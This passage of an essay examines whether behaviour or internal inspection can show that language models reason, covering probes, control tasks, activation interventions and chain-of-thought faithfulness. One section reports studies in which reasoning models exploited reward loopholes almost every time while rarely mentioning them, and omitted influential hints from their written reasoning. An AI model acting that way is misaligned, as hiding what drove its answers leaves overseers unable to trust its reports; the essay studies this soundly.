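A harder problem for Chen and colleagues is that their tiers may share a fault. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, a preprint whose current version replies to the *Nature* article, object that a series of tests is only as valid as the tests in it, and that a score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. A long series could help to expose this problem if exposure raised the scores on only some tests, but not if it raised them all. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*,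 similarly objects that claims that AGI has arrived confuse benchmark results, which can often be gamed, with flexibility in the real world.

Some critics think that knowing how language models work is enough to dismiss them, because they "just" multiply matrices or predict the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation rules out a mental one only if the two compete and the mechanical one is better. A woman's reaching for a glass can be explained by her nerve cells and also by her thirst, and few people think the first explanation refutes the second. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a small exercise in logic. Matrix multiplication also produces every answer, right or wrong, so mentioning it doesn't help predict which questions a model will get wrong. This reply seems correct, and the useful information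 about a model's insides is much more specific.

### One answer, many mechanisms

Konigsberg argues the opposite, that behaviour alone cannot support claims about reasoning or understanding. The same output can come from different mechanisms. A system that answers a maths problem correctly may have broken it into parts and solved them, recalled a similar problem, or exploited clues in the wording. Whether it reasoned depends on which of these it did, and an examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell. Konigsberg concludes, as Block did from his lookup machine, that the process matters. He adds that no improvement in benchmarks could remove the difficulty.

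The argument is sound for a single output. But an examiner can collect outputs o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on for different inputs, and the mechanism she is looking for has to belong to

M(o₁) ∩ M(o₂) ∩ M(o₃) ∩ …

The set of mechanisms that could produce what the observer has seen shrinks as she observes more behaviour. It will never shrink to one mechanism, because Moore's equivalent machines behave identically, but she may only need to rule out recall.

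Konigsberg's best examples work this way. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and the children called them "wugs", a word they could not have memorised because nobody used it. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose in a straight line with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as if they were turning one object in their heads at a steady speed. Someone who recorded only whether the answers were right would have missed this, but reaction times are still behaviour, as are the children's words.

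He is aware of this, and says that the psychologists who abandoned behaviourism went on using behaviour as evidence. Yet he says researchers have moved beyond the behavioural framework when they add an irrelevant sentence to a maths problem and see a model's score fall by more than 20 percentage points. So he seems to use "behavioural evaluation" to mean marking answers to a fixed set of questions right or wrong. His argument is strong against that practice but much weaker against an examiner like Pfungst.

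Choosing the right variation is still difficult, as one of his proposals shows. To tell reasoning from memory, he would set some problems with a familiar structure and new content, and others with a new structure and familiar content. He expects a reasoner to do better on the first kind and a memoriser on the second. But the new structure changes the answer, so a memoriser that recognises the content and repeats the old answer will be wrong. Checking whether its wrong answers match the old right ones would be more informative.

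Konigsberg and Chen's group also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Konigsberg distinguishes intelligence (what a system can do) from thinking (how it does it) and understanding (whether it grasps what the problem means). He accepts a high score as evidence of intelligence "in the thinnest sense". Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what a system can do, so some of the dispute is about which of these properties should be called intelligence. The rest is about predicting how a system will handle unfamiliar cases. Konigsberg gives the example of a diagnostic program that meets a combination of symptoms found nowhere in the medical literature. A program that works out what the symptoms mean together may diagnose the patient correctly, while one that matches patients to earlier cases may not, even if the two have been equally accurate so far.

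### Two networks that draw the same skull

Real networks can give the same outputs and be very different inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the position of a point (its coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre) and returns a colour. Running the network on every point produces the picture, which is a complete record of its behaviour. Nobody could compile such a record for a language model. Plotting each neuron's activity at every point also gives an image of that neuron's contribution, so a reader can see how the network builds up the final picture.

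One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolution experiment in which networks grew from simpler ones without aiming at a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to draw the same skull by the conventional method, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its error. The two outputs were the same, but the images produced by their individual neurons looked radically different. The evolved network's images were orderly and built on one another, while the trained network split its representation of a single idea into disconnected pieces and mixed them with pieces of other ideas. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation* and compare it to badly organised software, in which copies of the same instructions are scattered across many files.

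Suppose two networks draw the same symmetrical face. One computes how far each point is from the vertical midline, so a single set of neurons draws both eyes. The other has learnt each eye separately. If an engineer changes a weight that controls the size of an eye, both eyes change size in the first network, but only one does in the second. Kumar and colleagues changed their networks' weights in a similar way and found that the orderly networks were far better at producing sensible variations of the picture.

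Both networks draw the skull equally well, so an observer who cares only about present performance can ignore their internal differences. But the networks probably differ in how easily they could learn to draw a different skull, and Chollet's definition of intelligence emphasises this capacity. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models also have fractured representations, and that these harm their ability to generalise and to go on learning. However, a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent must always produce fractured representations.

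### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A second example involves a larger network and a familiar piece of science. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the kind used for language on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learnt to predict a planet's next positions very accurately. In the simulations, those positions follow from Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

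where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. It is tempting to conclude that a model which predicts the orbits so well has discovered the law.

To test this, they trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. A model that had been using Newton's law would have done this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predicted forces. It returned formulas with no physical meaning, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. When they started from the true state of each system, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

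Predicting orbits does not require a law of force. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by describing its orbit as an ellipse. The model may have found its own rules of thumb for continuing a curve, which would work for planets but not for a cannonball. The test could also have missed the law if the model contains it in a form that a little extra training does not reach, just as a person may use a rule of grammar without being able to apply it in a written exercise. The formulas changed from sample to sample, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

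Vafa and colleagues found all this by giving the model a new task and looking at its answers, without examining any neurons. Their findings support Konigsberg's view that accurate prediction doesn't establish the mechanism, and also the reply that a better-chosen task can reveal a good deal about the mechanism.

### What a probe finds

Researchers who do want to look inside often start with a probe, the simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues used to find facts their models did not state. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. She runs it on thousands of sentences and records its internal activity at each word as a list of numbers, h. She then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

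P(noun) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

is high for nouns and low for verbs. If the formula also works on sentences that she did not use to find the weights, the information was somewhere in h.

The probe may still have learnt to sort the words by itself, which a powerful probe can do if h contains enough to identify each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed a *control task* to check for this. The engineer gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "table" might always count as type 1 and "run" as type 2, and trains the same probe to predict these labels. The language model cannot have learnt them, so any success must come from the probe's own learning. If the probe gets 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones, the 97% is little evidence that the language model had learnt the real ones. A weaker probe with 96% and 70% would be much better evidence.

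A control task does not address the other difficulty, which is that the model may contain information without using it. Grzankowski explains this with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A soprano sings a word that means love on a high note, and a glass shatters. The meaning had nothing to do with it, since any word sung at that pitch would have shattered the glass. A probe might accurately read the word from the sound, but it would be a mistake to infer that the glass responded to the word's meaning. In Dretske's view, an internal state that correlates with something represents it only if the system came to use that state *because* it indicates that thing, as an animal might learn to raise an arm when a certain brain state signals fruit overhead.

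Dretske's requirement is controversial, but engineers have arrived at much the same one for practical reasons. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed particular kinds of information, such as parts of speech, from a language model's activity and measured how much worse it then predicted words. How easily a probe could find a piece of information was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

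### Changing what is inside

An experimenter can test whether a model uses information in its internal activity by altering that information and observing the effect. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) did this with a small model trained on the board game Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The model was given only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet it learnt to name legal next moves almost without error. The researchers trained probes to read the positions of the discs from the model's internal activity. They then adjusted that activity until the probes' output showed a board with one disc changed, and let the model continue.

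The model now proposed moves that were legal on the altered board. It made about 0.1 mistakes per position, compared with about 2.7 if it had kept proposing moves for the original board. Some of the altered boards could not arise in any legal game, so they could not have appeared in training and the model cannot have stored moves for them. This is good evidence that the model was using something like a picture of the board, but it is less certain how complete that picture was. When Vafa and colleagues trained similar models to fill in the whole board, the models often got discs wrong, but the wrong boards tended to allow the same next moves as the right ones.

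Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran similar experiments on a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a second network to translate its activity into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable topic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and features connected with Texas were active while it produced the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and with features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople".

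The model might have answered "Austin" only because the word often appears near "Dallas". If it had relied on that association alone, changing Texas to California should have made no difference. But the team also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined two facts and used an association at the same time. Choosing a single item from the list M(o) may therefore be a mistake.

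Interventions can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that an experimenter can change a model's answer by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Similarly, cutting a car's fuel line will stop the car but does not show how drivers brake. Activity far outside the model's normal range may also produce effects that would not otherwise occur. An intervention is therefore more convincing if it is small, if it changes the answer in the way the researchers predicted, and if removing the feature disrupts the behaviour that adding it produces.

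### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Konigsberg objects to treating this text as a much easier way to see the process, because it is one more output. A model that has learnt to produce text that looks like reasoning will do so whether or not the text describes what led to its answer. He cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer, but the model's written reasoning supported the new answer without mentioning the hint.

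Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured how often models trained to reason at length leave something that influenced their answer out of their written reasoning. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments where exploiting a loophole earned full marks. The models learnt to exploit it nearly every time, but in most of the environments their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. These models are now several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

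These figures come from hints that are easy to follow. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without working anything out, so its written reasoning need not mention the hint. METR (2025) repeated the experiment with hints that the models could use only by calculating, and the models then nearly always wrote the calculation down. This fits the earlier example of the model that can multiply only on paper, where most of the calculation may happen in the written steps. So written reasoning is better evidence of how a model solved a hard problem than of why it chose one of two easy options.

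Konigsberg also argues that if written reasoning were faithful, several attempts at the same question would agree. That does not follow, because a person who estimates the number of sweets in a jar by two different methods may get two answers and report both methods truthfully.

Lindsey and colleagues directly compared a model's account of its arithmetic with the mechanism it used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. An examiner who relied on this explanation would misunderstand how the model adds, even though they would be right that it can.

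### Are the insides appearances too?

A defender of step 5 can reply that looking inside only gives us more appearances. A reading of 0.83 from some neuron is also an observed result, like a tap of Hans's hoof, and someone has to interpret it. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a famous argument of this kind in 1714. He imagined a thinking machine as big as a mill, so that a visitor could walk around inside. Leibniz wrote that the visitor would find parts pushing one another, but never anything to explain a perception.

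An observer who has internal data certainly still has to interpret them. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely, while it ran three video games. In a simulation, they removed its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games. These transistors performed simple operations that the game happened to need, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The researchers had a complete record of the chip's activity, but the methods still failed to reveal how it processes information.

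The observer can therefore make both errors when looking inside a system as well. If a probe learns to work out the answer itself, the observer wrongly credits the system with it. The observer can also miss information by training the probe to detect the wrong distinction, as happened with the Othello model. Li and colleagues found that simple probes could not reliably tell black discs from white ones, but more complex probes could. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then found that simple probes worked very well when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The first team had missed this simpler form of the information because they had trained their probes to detect colour.

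The objection does not extend to addition, though. Leibniz was writing about perception, and a visitor to his mill might well fail to find a feeling. But a reader who opened Levesque's two books would see an endless list of sums in Book A and a method for carrying digits in Book B. She would have to interpret marks on paper in both cases, and she could still tell which one contains a method for adding. If every observation that needs interpreting is a mere appearance, then so is a thermometer reading, and calling something a mere appearance does not show that it isn't a measurement.

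Looking inside also lets an observer do two things that recording answers does not. She can change one part while keeping the question the same, to test whether that part affects the answer, whereas Pfungst could change only what reached the horse from outside. She can also learn which inputs to try. The tester with Moore's combination lock needed more than three years of keystrokes to be sure that no eight-digit code worked, but an engineer with the circuit diagram could read the code off it and type it in.

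She would still type them, because she might have misread the diagram. Interpretability researchers usually check their work against behaviour for the same reason. Calling a pattern the model's representation of Texas is a claim about what the pattern does, which is ultimately to affect the model's answers. The altered model's answer, "Sacramento", was evidence for the interpretation because the researchers could use the interpretation to predict that answer beforehand. If a claim about the inside predicted nothing about any answer, from the original model or an altered one, it would be very hard to distinguish from a made-up explanation of the numbers.

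Nobody has a circuit diagram of this quality for a large language model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then much of the computation remained unexplained. With coverage this limited, finding a mechanism can be strong evidence for a capacity, but failing to find one is weak evidence against it, as with a negative scan of an unresponsive patient.
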